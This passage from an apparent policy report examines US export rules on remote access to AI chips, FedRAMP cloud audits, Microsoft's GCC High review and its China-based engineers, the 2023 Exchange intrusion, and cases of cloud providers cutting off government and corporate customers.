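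The rule controls the chips rather than the rental service. Anyone who exports an advanced AI chip, or moves it between or within foreign countries, needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing to certain customers. These customers are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran, Libya and Sudan.

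The restrictions depend on where the customer is headquartered, regardless of where the data centre is. They can therefore affect a data centre in Norway if its large customer belongs to a group based in Shanghai. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) incorrectly describes them as covering data centres in the embargoed countries.

Chip exporters and data centres must therefore investigate their customers, including whether persons in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control them. A company registered in Singapore with a Chinese ultimate parent counts as Chinese. The definition of knowledge that BIS quoted in 2009 applies, so a data centre that suspects such ownership or control takes a legal risk if it avoids asking.

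A data centre that begins to serve such customers above the threshold after receiving the chips needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the control also applies to foreign-made servers containing American components, however small a part of the machine they are. Export law normally exempts a foreign product with only a little American content.

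The threshold for "significant" computing is 12,000,000 TPP. The rule counts "linked data centres", which share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system, together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading one customer over several of its own sites. The customer might still split its work between two unrelated operators, as under Egan and Heim's scheme.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or posts on a social network, are exempt because BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. This exemption depends on the purpose of the workload, which a data centre may struggle to establish because the same chips could rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. A data centre that relies on the exemption needs the customer's assurance, a contractual right to inspect, or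 a way to distinguish the two workloads using metadata.

Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence. After that, those without one face "future export restrictions", so the main threat is losing access to new chips. The deadline also changes BIS's position from May, when it told genuine data centre operators that they could keep using their chips until further notice. Morrison Foerster calls some of the claims in the new rule about whether past arrangements were legal "contestable".

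The rule already applies, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies contest the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. BIS will consider licence applications case by case, so a Chinese customer above the threshold may still get its computing if BIS grants a licence.

According to the law firm Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the rule "materially narrows" but does not entirely overturn the 2009 opinion that remote use is not an export.

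### What the threshold means in chips

An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,830. Dividing the threshold by that figure shows that a data centre can rent about 760 H200s to a Chinese company without a licence. Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion and has a TPP of 36,000, which lowers the limit to about 330 chips.

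The same conversion shows how far American rules have moved since 2023. In the table, the figures for the AI order assume 16-bit numbers.

| Rule | Threshold | H200 chips | B200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI order, October 2023: size of training cluster | 10^20 operations per second | about 101,000 | about 44,000 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025: certificate to BIS before export | 253,000,000 TPP | about 16,000 | about 7,000 |
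| Rule of November 2026: computing for listed customers | 12,000,000 TPP | about 760 | about 330 |

These thresholds trigger different duties, so the table does not measure strictness. It does show that the newest one applies to much smaller operations.

A threshold in TPP measures the speed of the machines, not how long a customer uses them. At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP is a peak of 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, a customer just under the threshold would get 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, or about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, just short of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. At that rate, the customer could train the 70-billion-parameter model from the ministry example in about eight months, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years. The TPP threshold therefore makes it impractical to train a frontier model in one data centre without a licence, but a customer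 could still train a smaller model that could be useful to an army.

It also allows companies to run models on a large scale. The same machines could summarise the benefits ministry's million annual claims in about 40 minutes. A Chinese company could use them to serve a sizeable business or run many AI agents without anyone needing a licence.

### What the rule leaves alone

The rule does not test whether a workload is safe. A Dutch company could use 50,000 chips in Norway to train a model that helps amateurs make a pathogen, and the data centre would not have to report it to the United States. A Chinese hospital group that rented 1,000 chips to read X-rays would need its provider to have a licence. BIS justifies the rule partly by citing dangerous uses, including weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage, but it uses the location of the customer's headquarters as a proxy for danger,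 which is much easier to check than the content of a workload. As a result, a government cannot use the rule to find out who is training frontier models, as it could with Egan and Heim's scheme.

The rule seems to exclude computing inside the United States as well. The licence requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it, or transfers it within a foreign country, and renting out a chip that stays in Virginia involves none of these. BIS describes its target as "overseas data centers". A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia would therefore still come under the 2009 reasoning, unless sanctions or another restriction applied to it. If enacted, the Remote Access Security Act would give BIS authority over this kind of access.

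The rule's separate licence requirement for five countries may matter more to governments. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Chips going to companies with American headquarters are exempt if the companies' suppliers meet certain reporting requirements, which Stan describes as monthly reports. A Brazilian ministry that wants its own machines for sensitive work must therefore wait for an American licence, while AWS or Microsoft can install the same chips in Brazil without one and rent them to the ministry. This gives public bodies in the five countries another reason to depend on American hyperscalers.

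The United States can also put pressure on governments that tolerate evasion. Possible consequences listed by BIS include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the export-control system. A country with a large data centre industry would have to supervise foreign customers for the US government or risk its supply of chips.

Public bodies in the embargoed countries may count as customers of concern, because the text refers to an "entity" headquartered in such a country, and a Libyan ministry is presumably one. However, few ministries anywhere would come near the 760-chip threshold.

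No one can yet say how well any of this works. In early December 2026 the rule had been in force for little over two weeks, and the first deadline was more than two months away. Only licence decisions and enforcement cases will show whether data centres find out what the rule requires them to, and whether BIS has the staff to check.

### Europe, Britain and China

The EU does not appear to have a comparable duty for cloud providers. Its AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when the compute used to train a model crosses 10^25 FLOP. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires cloud providers to manage security risks and report serious incidents. It requires identity checks for people who register internet domain names, but not for those who rent servers.

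Britain's network security regulations of 2018 similarly impose security and incident-reporting duties on cloud providers, but no general duty to verify customers. Providers in both places must obey sanctions, so they have reason to screen customers' names against official lists. This screening would identify a sanctioned bank, but not an unknown company planning to train a very large model.

China has the broadest identity rule of the four. Under Article 21 of its 2022 law against telecom and online fraud, companies that offer cloud services, server hosting or rented server space must obtain customers' real identities before serving them. The rule applies to customers of any nationality and sets no minimum size or computing-power threshold. Article 21 is meant to catch fraud and does not require anyone to report the training of a model, so providers may not know what their customers are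 training.

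## Audits and investigations of government clouds

Cloud providers use customer checks to learn who is using their machines, but a government that rents those machines needs to know what the provider is doing. It can audit the provider before buying and investigate after something goes wrong. American agencies have done both, and the results are not very reassuring.

### How FedRAMP authorises a service

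According to Young (2024), in *FedRAMP Policy Memo*, the White House budget office set up FedRAMP in December 2011 to help agencies move to the cloud safely and more quickly. Before then, each agency vetted cloud services itself, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same federal requirements differently. FedRAMP is meant to let all agencies rely on a single review of each service.

On the older route, now called Rev5, a provider usually needs an agency to sponsor it. The provider hires an outside assessor, who tests the service against a long list of security controls published by NIST. The sponsoring agency studies the results and, if it accepts the risk, signs an authorisation and can start using the service. FedRAMP then reviews the whole package. If FedRAMP approves it, other agencies can rely on the same package.

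The provider pays the assessor, who therefore has a reason not to upset the client. FedRAMP accepts assessments only from firms it recognises, and a firm that loses its recognition twice can't get it back, according to the programme's rules on assessors (FedRAMP, 2026). The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, told the non-profit newsroom ProPublica that the system creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards. Yet FedRAMP has encouraged assessors to pass on, in confidence, criticisms they would not put to their clients, which suggests that the official reports are not always frank.

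FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires a cloud provider to show that each security measure exists and works. If its documents describe a firewall that blocks certain traffic, the provider has to show the assessor the firewall's settings and demonstrate that it blocks that traffic. The assessor must examine the measures themselves, including the underlying code where appropriate, and can't rely on documents and screenshots alone. Providers may offer a sample of their systems if they explain how they chose it.

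After approval, an outside assessor returns every year. Under Rev5, the assessor checks a core list of controls and anything that failed last time at each yearly visit, and all other controls at least once every three years. FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) also requires a report every three months on planned changes and security incidents. Agencies must read each report and consider whether they still accept the risk. The report lists every agency that uses the service directly. Market data lack this kind of information on government dependence, but providers don't have to publish the list. For some security incidents, the 2026 rules cut the deadline for notice to as little as 15 minutes, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

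### What FedRAMP 20x changes

FedRAMP began a faster route, called 20x, in 2025 and opened it to all providers in the summer of 2026, as FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced. A provider on this route applies directly to FedRAMP, without a sponsoring agency, and must meet a set of "key security indicators", which are short statements of what should be true of a secure service. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) is that, wherever reasonable, engineers change a system by installing a new recorded version instead of altering a running machine by hand.

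Software checks many of these indicators and stores the results. The requirements depend on the certification class, which ranges from A (the lightest) to D (the strictest). The table combines the assessment rules with the certification rules in FedRAMP (2026).

| Class under 20x | Yearly FedRAMP assessment | Automated checks per indicator | History of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Optional, if the service recently passed an audit under another accepted standard | Optional | Optional |
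| B | Required | At least 1, recommended | Recommended |
| C | Required | At least 2 | 6 months |
| D | Required | At least 4 | 18 months |

The new rules become mandatory for existing services on 1 January 2027, and FedRAMP will take no new Rev5 applications after 11 June 2027. In June 2026, FedRAMP was still preparing a pilot for Class D.

Frequent automatic checks should be better than a yearly visit at catching some failures. If an engineer switches off encryption on a database in March, a program can detect the change that same month. But the provider builds these checks and runs them on its own systems, so somebody else has to judge whether they test the right things. FedRAMP has few people to do this. In March 2026 ProPublica reported that about two dozen employees remained after the Trump administration's cuts, and that the yearly budget of $10 million was the lowest in a decade,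 while the programme was issuing authorisations at a record pace.

The government has also narrowed its description of FedRAMP's role. The 2024 White House memo called for an expert programme that could test providers' security claims. GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough", only to make sure that agencies have the information to decide. Many agencies lack the staff to make that judgement, so they rely on the provider and the assessor it pays.

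### Five years on GCC High

Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High, or GCC High, is a version of its Office 365 email and office software for highly sensitive but unclassified government work. The Justice Department approved it in early 2020, after an outside assessment and its own review, and soon used it throughout the department. GCC High's application for authorization reached FedRAMP that April and stayed there for most of five years. ProPublica reconstructed FedRAMP's review from internal memos, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

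Much of the dispute concerned data flow diagrams, which trace data from server to server and mark where encryption begins and ends. Without one, a reviewer can't tell whether a message crosses part of the system in readable form. FedRAMP asked for a diagram of every service in GCC High. When Microsoft objected that this was too hard, the reviewers suggested starting with email. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where the data was encrypted and decrypted. Members of the FedRAMP team said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied the level of detail FedRAMP had requested.

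John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact for the review, blamed the lack of any standard for such drawings. That may explain some of the confusion, but FedRAMP had sent the company a template. Two people who had worked on Microsoft's government cloud services gave ProPublica a more worrying explanation. They said the company's own engineers had struggled to map the services. Microsoft had built them partly on decades-old code.

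A former FedRAMP reviewer said that Coalfire and Kratos, two assessors Microsoft had hired, privately admitted they could hardly get the information they needed. Kratos denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet and says Microsoft submitted every required diagram. If the reviewer is right, the official assessment that agencies relied on was more favorable than the assessors' actual opinion.

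In October 2023 FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review and told Microsoft that it would have to start again. Over more than three years, his staff had spent 480 hours on the review, about 12 weeks of work for one person, and held 18 technical sessions with the company. The system already contained the Justice Department's records.

Microsoft asked the Justice Department for help. At a meeting that December, the department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, took Microsoft's side and criticised FedRAMP's work, according to two people who were there. Rogers had approved GCC High in 2020. Her department had a stake in the result because it already depended on the product and, without FedRAMP's approval, would have to answer for any serious breach on its own. Rogers joined Microsoft in 2025. The company says her hiring had "absolutely no connection" with the review.

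A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team. The team managed to examine two services, email and Teams, and found fundamental problems, including in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how promptly it fixed them. In its summary, the team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway, on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a cover report warning of unknown risks. The team explained in the summary that a refusal would affect several agencies already using the product.

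Microsoft rejects the criticism. In the post *Built on Trust*, Lorimer (2026), the executive in charge of Office 365 engineering, calls the reporting flawed and the technical review exhaustive. Lorimer argues that, for a service of this size, it is normal to have long exchanges with reviewers and to receive authorisation with a plan to fix the remaining problems. GSA did not answer ProPublica's questions about GCC High, but said that FedRAMP had strengthened its oversight since 2020.

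ProPublica's account includes no break-in to GCC High. The reviewers complained that they couldn't tell whether its encryption was weak, and the missing diagrams don't prove that it was. That uncertainty would have been reason enough to refuse a product nobody used yet, but by late 2024 a refusal would have disrupted the Justice and Energy departments and a good part of the defence industry. Delay also hurt Microsoft less than it would have hurt a newcomer, because agencies could adopt the product while FedRAMP was still reviewing it, and each agency that did so made a refusal harder. FedRAMP could have avoided this only by deciding early or by stopping agencies from deploying the product until it had decided.

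### Engineers in China and their escorts

The GCC High reviewers knew what information they lacked, but auditors can also overlook an arrangement because nobody has told them to look for it.

The Pentagon requires anyone who handles its most sensitive unclassified data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident. Microsoft maintains its cloud with engineers around the world, including in China. In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that the company had handled this requirement for almost a decade by using "digital escorts", who were Americans with security clearances. When a system needed work, an engineer in China met an escort on a video call and sent over the commands, and the escort entered them into the government's cloud.

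Escorts were supposed to prevent spying and sabotage, but many could not understand the commands they entered. One contractor advertised the job at $18 an hour and required a clearance, but listed particular technical skills only as preferred. The contractor's team of about 50 handled hundreds of these exchanges a month with engineers in China. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the escort system, said an escort would have no idea if a script labelled as a repair was malicious. Erickson also thought such a script could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

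Microsoft told ProPublica that its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that an internal procedure called Lockbox screened requests for safety. A former Microsoft vice-president cited audit logs as another safeguard. ProPublica did not find an attack through an escort, and acknowledged that it would be hard to know whether there had been one.

Microsoft also said that it had disclosed the arrangement in its applications for government approval. ProPublica then obtained a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the Defense Department and found that it did not mention China or foreign engineers. An outside assessor, FedRAMP and the Pentagon's IT agency should all have seen such documents. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under President Biden, told ProPublica that he probably should have known about the escorts. Assessors compare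 a provider's systems with the provider's description of them, so a system can pass every test even if the description leaves out who writes the commands.

ProPublica found that Microsoft had also used its global workforce, including staff in China, for parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. A Justice employee said that officials there learned of the practice in GCC High from ProPublica's reporting. Microsoft says it told Justice officials about it before 2020 but acknowledges that the written security plan for GCC High did not mention foreign engineers.

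Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon systems within days of ProPublica's first report, and later for other government systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access the department's systems, according to ProPublica. In August he issued a warning to Microsoft, and the department began an audit and an inquiry, ProPublica reported.

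The rules that followed in September were less strict than Hegseth's post. ProPublica reported that they exclude staff from adversarial countries but still let engineers from other countries work under escort. Escorts must now be technically qualified in the system being worked on. Providers must log the identities and countries of origin of the engineer and escort, the commands they ran and the settings they changed. The Pentagon was still investigating in March 2026.

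The case suggests that someone who repairs the host machines may be able to slow or stop a government's AI workload, and perhaps read it, without having an account with the agency that runs it. That person would not appear in the agency's list of users. Investigators could discover the access afterwards from a log of the commands, if they can obtain it.

### Who had the logs in 2023

Investigators of an earlier theft could learn only as much as their access to logs allowed. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people in Microsoft's cloud. Their targets included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and they took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The official American inquiry is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review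 Board, which brought together senior officials and private-sector security experts.

The hackers had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and had meant to retire in 2021. Cloud services use such keys to sign tokens, which prove that a user has logged in, so the hackers could make their own tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open government and business mailboxes too. In principle, it could open almost any mailbox on the service.

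The State Department detected the intrusion, which Microsoft had not noticed, because it paid for a premium licence that included a log of every time someone opened a mailbox item. The department's security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alarm when an unfamiliar application read someone's mail. The alarm went off on 16 June 2023, and the department called Microsoft the same day.

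| Party | Records it had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | Detailed mailbox logs, through the premium licence | Discovered the theft |
| Commerce Department | No detailed logs until Microsoft switched them on afterwards | Could not examine the earlier activity fully |
| British victims | No detailed logs | Britain's cyber security agency struggled to verify Microsoft's account |
| Microsoft | Its own internal logs | Identified victims, but not how the hackers got the key |

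Microsoft initially gave the Commerce Department 21 June as the date the hackers first entered, but logs that the company supplied later put the first entry on 6 June. The department could not have corrected the date by itself because the detailed logs for that period had never existed. Buying the premium licence would not have been enough to detect the intrusion. The State Department had three years' experience of writing alarms based on such logs, and the Board heard that few organisations studied them closely.

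The Board blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also criticised the company for leaving a mistaken explanation of the theft uncorrected for six months. Microsoft said it would strengthen its systems and add better sensors and logs, according to Fortune (2024). FedRAMP had authorised the government service from which the hackers stole the mail. The Board found that federal compliance rules did not consistently require sound handling of keys and tokens, so a service could meet the rules and still be vulnerable to this attack.

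By the time the Board reported, Microsoft had moved away from offering detailed security logs only as a paid extra. The Board wanted all providers to go further and give customers free logs of every access to their business data, including access by the provider's own staff, with at least six months of history. It asked FedRAMP to require free access to such logs. It also recommended special reviews after serious incidents and regular re-examination of old authorisations for widely used services.

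Record-keeping rules have since become stricter. Under the 2026 rules, assessors of Rev5 services at Class B and above must check every year that the provider logs events, reviews the logs and retains them. The Pentagon's September 2025 rules also require a record of escorted work. Neither requirement by itself gives the customer a copy of the records. Commerce's problem in 2023 was that it had to ask Microsoft what had happened in Commerce's own mailboxes.

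Even this inquiry's report does not mention the escorts, although Microsoft cooperated fully and 20 organisations provided evidence. Sherman was a member of the Board. The Board's task was to examine one intrusion and the login systems behind it, so it had no particular reason to ask who maintained the Pentagon's servers.

### When the workload is AI

An American benefits agency might run the claims summariser from earlier sections on a model service with a FedRAMP certificate. An assessor will have checked, for example, who can administer the service, whether it encrypts claims in transit and how it handles incidents. But the FedRAMP rules on independent assessment contain no test of an AI model's accuracy or behaviour, so a certified service could run a summariser that leaves out the medical evidence in every tenth claim.

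To investigate those summaries, the agency would need a record of each request and answer, the model version, and the instructions the model had received. It can log most of this in its own application, but it depends on the provider for other records, such as whether the provider changed the model or a safety filter, and whether anyone read the claims during a check for abuse. The record of anyone reading the claims would be the AI equivalent of the mailbox log that exposed the 2023 theft. The Board's logging proposal would cover that record if the claims count as business data, as they surely should, but it is only a recommendation. A FedRAMP certificate does not give the agency a general right to inspect the model, so the agency has to negotiate one in its contract.

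An agency should settle what the provider must disclose before it depends on the service. The Trump administration is encouraging agencies to adopt cloud-based AI tools, as ProPublica notes, and these tools draw on large amounts of sensitive information. If caseworkers come to rely on the summaries before the terms are settled, the agency will negotiate from much the same position as FedRAMP did in 2024.

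Six AI companies agreed in 2026 to hire outside auditors, who might examine some of what FedRAMP leaves out. An audit of a developer's internal controls might not cover the cloud where a government customer runs the model. If another company hosts the model, the auditor would also need that company's records to find out who had access to the agency's claims. The findings could count towards a FedRAMP certificate only if the auditor were also a FedRAMP-recognised assessor. The auditors will also have the same potential conflict of interest as the firms that assessed GCC High, because the companies they audit will hire them.

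## Cases of providers cutting off customers, and foreign legal orders

An auditor can establish who is able to stop a government's workload, but not whether they would do it. The evidence on that comes from a few disputes that reached the press or the courts. The useful details in each are what the provider knew about its customer and how it knew, what it switched off, who made the decision, and what the customer did next.

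### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's surveillance agency, roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft Azure. Its officers could replay and analyse the content of millions of calls a day, according to Davies and Abraham's *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (2026). According to leaked Microsoft documents, 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were held in the Netherlands. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* notes that not all of this data necessarily belonged to Unit 8200. If all 11,500 terabytes were audio at 128 kilobits per second, they would amount to about 200 million hours.

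Microsoft had investigated Israel's defence ministry only months earlier. In May, it announced that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and found no evidence that the ministry had broken the terms of service (Microsoft, 2025). It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did in its government cloud, which other providers supplied. But if the later reports are right, the recordings were stored in Microsoft's own data centres.

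After The Guardian's report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Microsoft and its lawyers read the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not open the customer's files. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions, including some storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

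Some news reports stated the finding more firmly than Smith did. SecurityWeek, carrying an Associated Press story, wrote that the review had determined that Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance. Smith could not go that far, because billing records can show that a customer stores an enormous amount of data and pays for AI services, but not that the data consists of phone calls. The claim about phone calls came from the journalists' sources, and Smith thanked The Guardian for information that Microsoft could not obtain under its privacy commitments.

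Some Microsoft employees may have known more about Unit 8200's data than the company's billing department did. Microsoft says its chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not know what kind of data the unit intended to store. Davies and Abraham report that senior people at headquarters worried that staff at the Israeli subsidiary had not been fully open with them. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were reservists. The head of the Israeli business left in 2026 after a controversy over violations of the company's ethics code, according to local media, and several other managers reportedly left too. Microsoft's published findings do not mention the departures.

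Cutting off the services probably did little to deprive Unit 8200 of its recordings. The unit appears to have moved the data out of the country within days of the first article and planned to put it on AWS, according to GeekWire's summary of The Guardian's reporting. Microsoft disabled the services 50 days after that article. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon answered The Guardian's questions. The unit lost access to some tools and had to move, but a large customer with warning and another provider to move to could limit the damage.

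The final report, Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, came out in June 2026 and left the findings unchanged. It adds that Microsoft discussed the suspension with the ministry and gave it a chance to show that its use was consistent with the terms. This was something like a hearing, but it was held by the same company that had gathered the evidence and made the decision, and Heim and colleagues wanted to keep those roles separate.

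Microsoft also promised more checks before it signs national-security contracts, periodic reviews when circumstances change, clearer guidance for staff and a channel for anonymous concerns. It will re-examine how it handles security clearances in some countries, which may matter most because an employee with a foreign government's clearance may be unable to tell headquarters what the customer is doing. None of these measures lets Microsoft read a customer's data, so it will still depend on insiders and journalists to learn what a customer is using large amounts of storage for.

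### The prosecutor's email

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes and similar offences. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* explains that American companies may not provide a sanctioned person with financial, material or technological services, and that violators risk 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Microsoft could therefore comply with the sanctions knowing only Khan's name and nothing about his workload.

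That May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address, according to court staff, and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (Quell, 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*). Microsoft said it had been in touch with the court since February "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", but had never ceased or suspended its services to the ICC. Smith repeated the denial to journalists, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

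Both accounts could be true, since closing one man's account does not end service to an institution with hundreds of other accounts. Microsoft also did not say in its sentence who disconnected the account. In the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Hugh Milward, a senior director in Microsoft's legal and external affairs department, was more definite. He told British MPs in February 2026 that the court, "not Microsoft", had decided to turn off the email. Microsoft later asked Parliament to correct his testimony, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

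The court has not published a comparable version of events, and it did not answer questions from the news site Justice Info. The control plane's logs should show whether a court administrator or a Microsoft employee disabled the account, but neither the court nor Microsoft has released them. Even if a court administrator did it, the reason was a threat of American penalties against Microsoft.

The British government did not investigate further. In June 2025 a parliamentarian asked what the case meant for the government's own use of Microsoft products. Ministers replied in July that they understood Microsoft had strongly denied blocking the account and that it would be inappropriate to comment further, according to Parallel Parliament's *Microsoft* (2025). They did not say whether a ministry could lose an official's account in the same way.

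The court backed up its evidence because it feared that Microsoft would have to withdraw. In October 2025 it confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source package from a German public company. Its dependence goes well beyond office software. The prosecutor's office built an evidence-management project with help from Microsoft and Accenture. It also has a five-year, $2.5 million contract with the American software company Relativity, and an online portal that uses AI to sort the material that witnesses, governments and others submit. Replacing Office doesn't change any of this, and it is unclear how far the court has got.

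By the end of 2025 the sanctions covered eleven people: Khan, two deputy prosecutors and eight judges. Trump had reportedly considered sanctioning the whole court. Benjamin Thorne, a law lecturer at the University of Reading, told Justice Info that this would halt its work, whereas the existing sanctions had mostly complicated it. A provider might also cancel more than the law requires because the terms are vague and the penalties severe. Lawyers call this overcompliance, and the Dutch government, as the court's host, has been talking to its suppliers to prevent it.

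### Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy runs one of India's largest oil refineries and more than 6,000 filling stations. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara. On 18 July 2025 the European Union added Nayara to its sanctions list, and on 22 July Nayara's staff lost access to Microsoft's Outlook email and Teams. India does not apply EU sanctions, and the United States had not sanctioned Nayara.

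Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, complaining that Microsoft had acted unilaterally and without notice, and had cut it off from its own data even though it had paid for its licences. Reuters reported that Nayara meanwhile moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider. Microsoft restored the service about eight days after suspending it, before the court ruled, and Nayara dropped the case. Microsoft said it was in discussions with the EU about continuity of service.

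Microsoft did not publish its legal reasoning. EU sanctions bind companies set up in the EU and business done there, so they can affect an American group with large European subsidiaries. But Nayara was still on the sanctions list when Microsoft restored its email. Either Microsoft had first read its duties too broadly, or it found a lawful way to keep serving the customer. A court judgment might have settled which explanation was right, and might have clarified whether a local court could protect other Indian customers.

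The case involved ordinary office software at a private company, not a government's AI. It matters here because the law that triggered the suspension came from neither the customer's country nor the provider's. A ministry that worries only about orders from Washington may miss some of the risk, particularly if its contractors have foreign shareholders.

### The Nimbus contract

Google and Amazon have supplied Israel's government, including its military, with cloud services since 2021 under Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion. In October 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on the contract's terms, citing leaked Israeli finance ministry documents and people familiar with the negotiations.

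One reported contract term forbids Amazon and Google to suspend or restrict Israel's access, even if Israel's use breaches their ordinary terms of service. Israeli officials had feared that employees, shareholders or foreign courts would press the companies to withdraw. Amazon and Google would still be physically able to do what Microsoft did to Unit 8200, but if the report is accurate, doing so would break the contract and bring penalties.

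The other term concerns foreign orders for data. Courts and agencies often forbid a provider to tell its customer about such an order. According to the report, the companies agreed to make a payment to the Israeli government whenever they handed over its data under a secret order, and the sum would identify the country that had issued it. The code was the country's telephone prefix, filled up with zeros to four digits:

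| Country that issued the order | Prefix | Payment in shekels |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1,000 |
| Italy | 39 | 3,900 |
| Company may not reveal even the country | none | 100,000 |

Israel would learn from the payment that a foreign authority had taken files, but not which ones. A secrecy order is meant to prevent Israel from learning even that much. American legal experts told The Guardian that such a signal could put a company in breach of its obligations at home.

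Google said it was categorically wrong to suggest that it would evade its legal obligations. Amazon said it had no process for getting around its confidentiality duties under lawful orders. Israel's finance ministry denied making companies break the law. These denials don't settle what the contract contains, and nobody has shown that either company ever made such a payment.

If the reporting on Nimbus is accurate, a government with enough money and more than one bidder can negotiate some limits on a provider's power to cut it off. The Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic later went to court over that kind of power. A council that buys cloud services through a reseller on standard terms has no leverage to negotiate such limits. No customer can negotiate away a provider's duty to obey the law of its home country.

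### What the cases have in common

| Case | What the provider relied on | What stopped | Who decided | What the customer did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 8200 | Press reports and its own business records | Some storage and AI services | Microsoft | Reportedly moved the data, with AWS as the planned destination |
| ICC prosecutor | A name on a US sanctions list | One official's account | Disputed | Used Proton Mail; the court chose openDesk |
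| Nayara | A name on an EU sanctions list | Email and Teams, for about eight days | Microsoft | Sued and used an Indian email service |
| Nimbus | Not applicable | Nothing, as far as is known | Contract reportedly bars the providers from restricting use | Still a customer |

The cases show that Microsoft can disable part of a military customer's service without reading its files, and that a sanctions listing can lead to a loss of service within days. But they can't show how often this happens, because they became public only when somebody leaked, complained or sued. A suspension that both sides kept quiet would be missing from the public record. All three cut-offs involve Microsoft, which could reflect its policies, the number of institutions that use its email, or where reporters looked.

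Even a record without any cutoffs would offer little reassurance. If none of the roughly 1,100 British public bodies in Computer Weekly's spending data lost a cloud service for political or legal reasons in a given year, the true yearly risk could still, by a standard statistical rule, be as high as 3 in 1,100, or about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. That calculation assumes that each body's risk is independent, but sanctions on a country could affect all of them on the same day, as they did the hyperscalers' customers in Russia.

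The cases provide even less evidence about AI. Only Microsoft's action against Unit 8200 is known to have stopped AI services, and the company has not said which ones or how losing them affected the unit.

### Orders to hand over data

Sanctions stop a service, but under an order for data the provider gives the authorities a copy of the data while the service keeps running, and the customer may never find out.

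The best-known American law on access to data stored abroad is the CLOUD Act of 2018. In 2013, Microsoft refused to comply with a warrant for emails it kept in Dublin, and an appeals court agreed that the warrant did not cover data stored in Ireland. Congress passed the Act in response to this dispute, while the case was before the Supreme Court. A provider under American jurisdiction must now produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever it stores it. An American order can therefore cover a British benefits ministry's claims even if they are kept in an AWS data centre in London.

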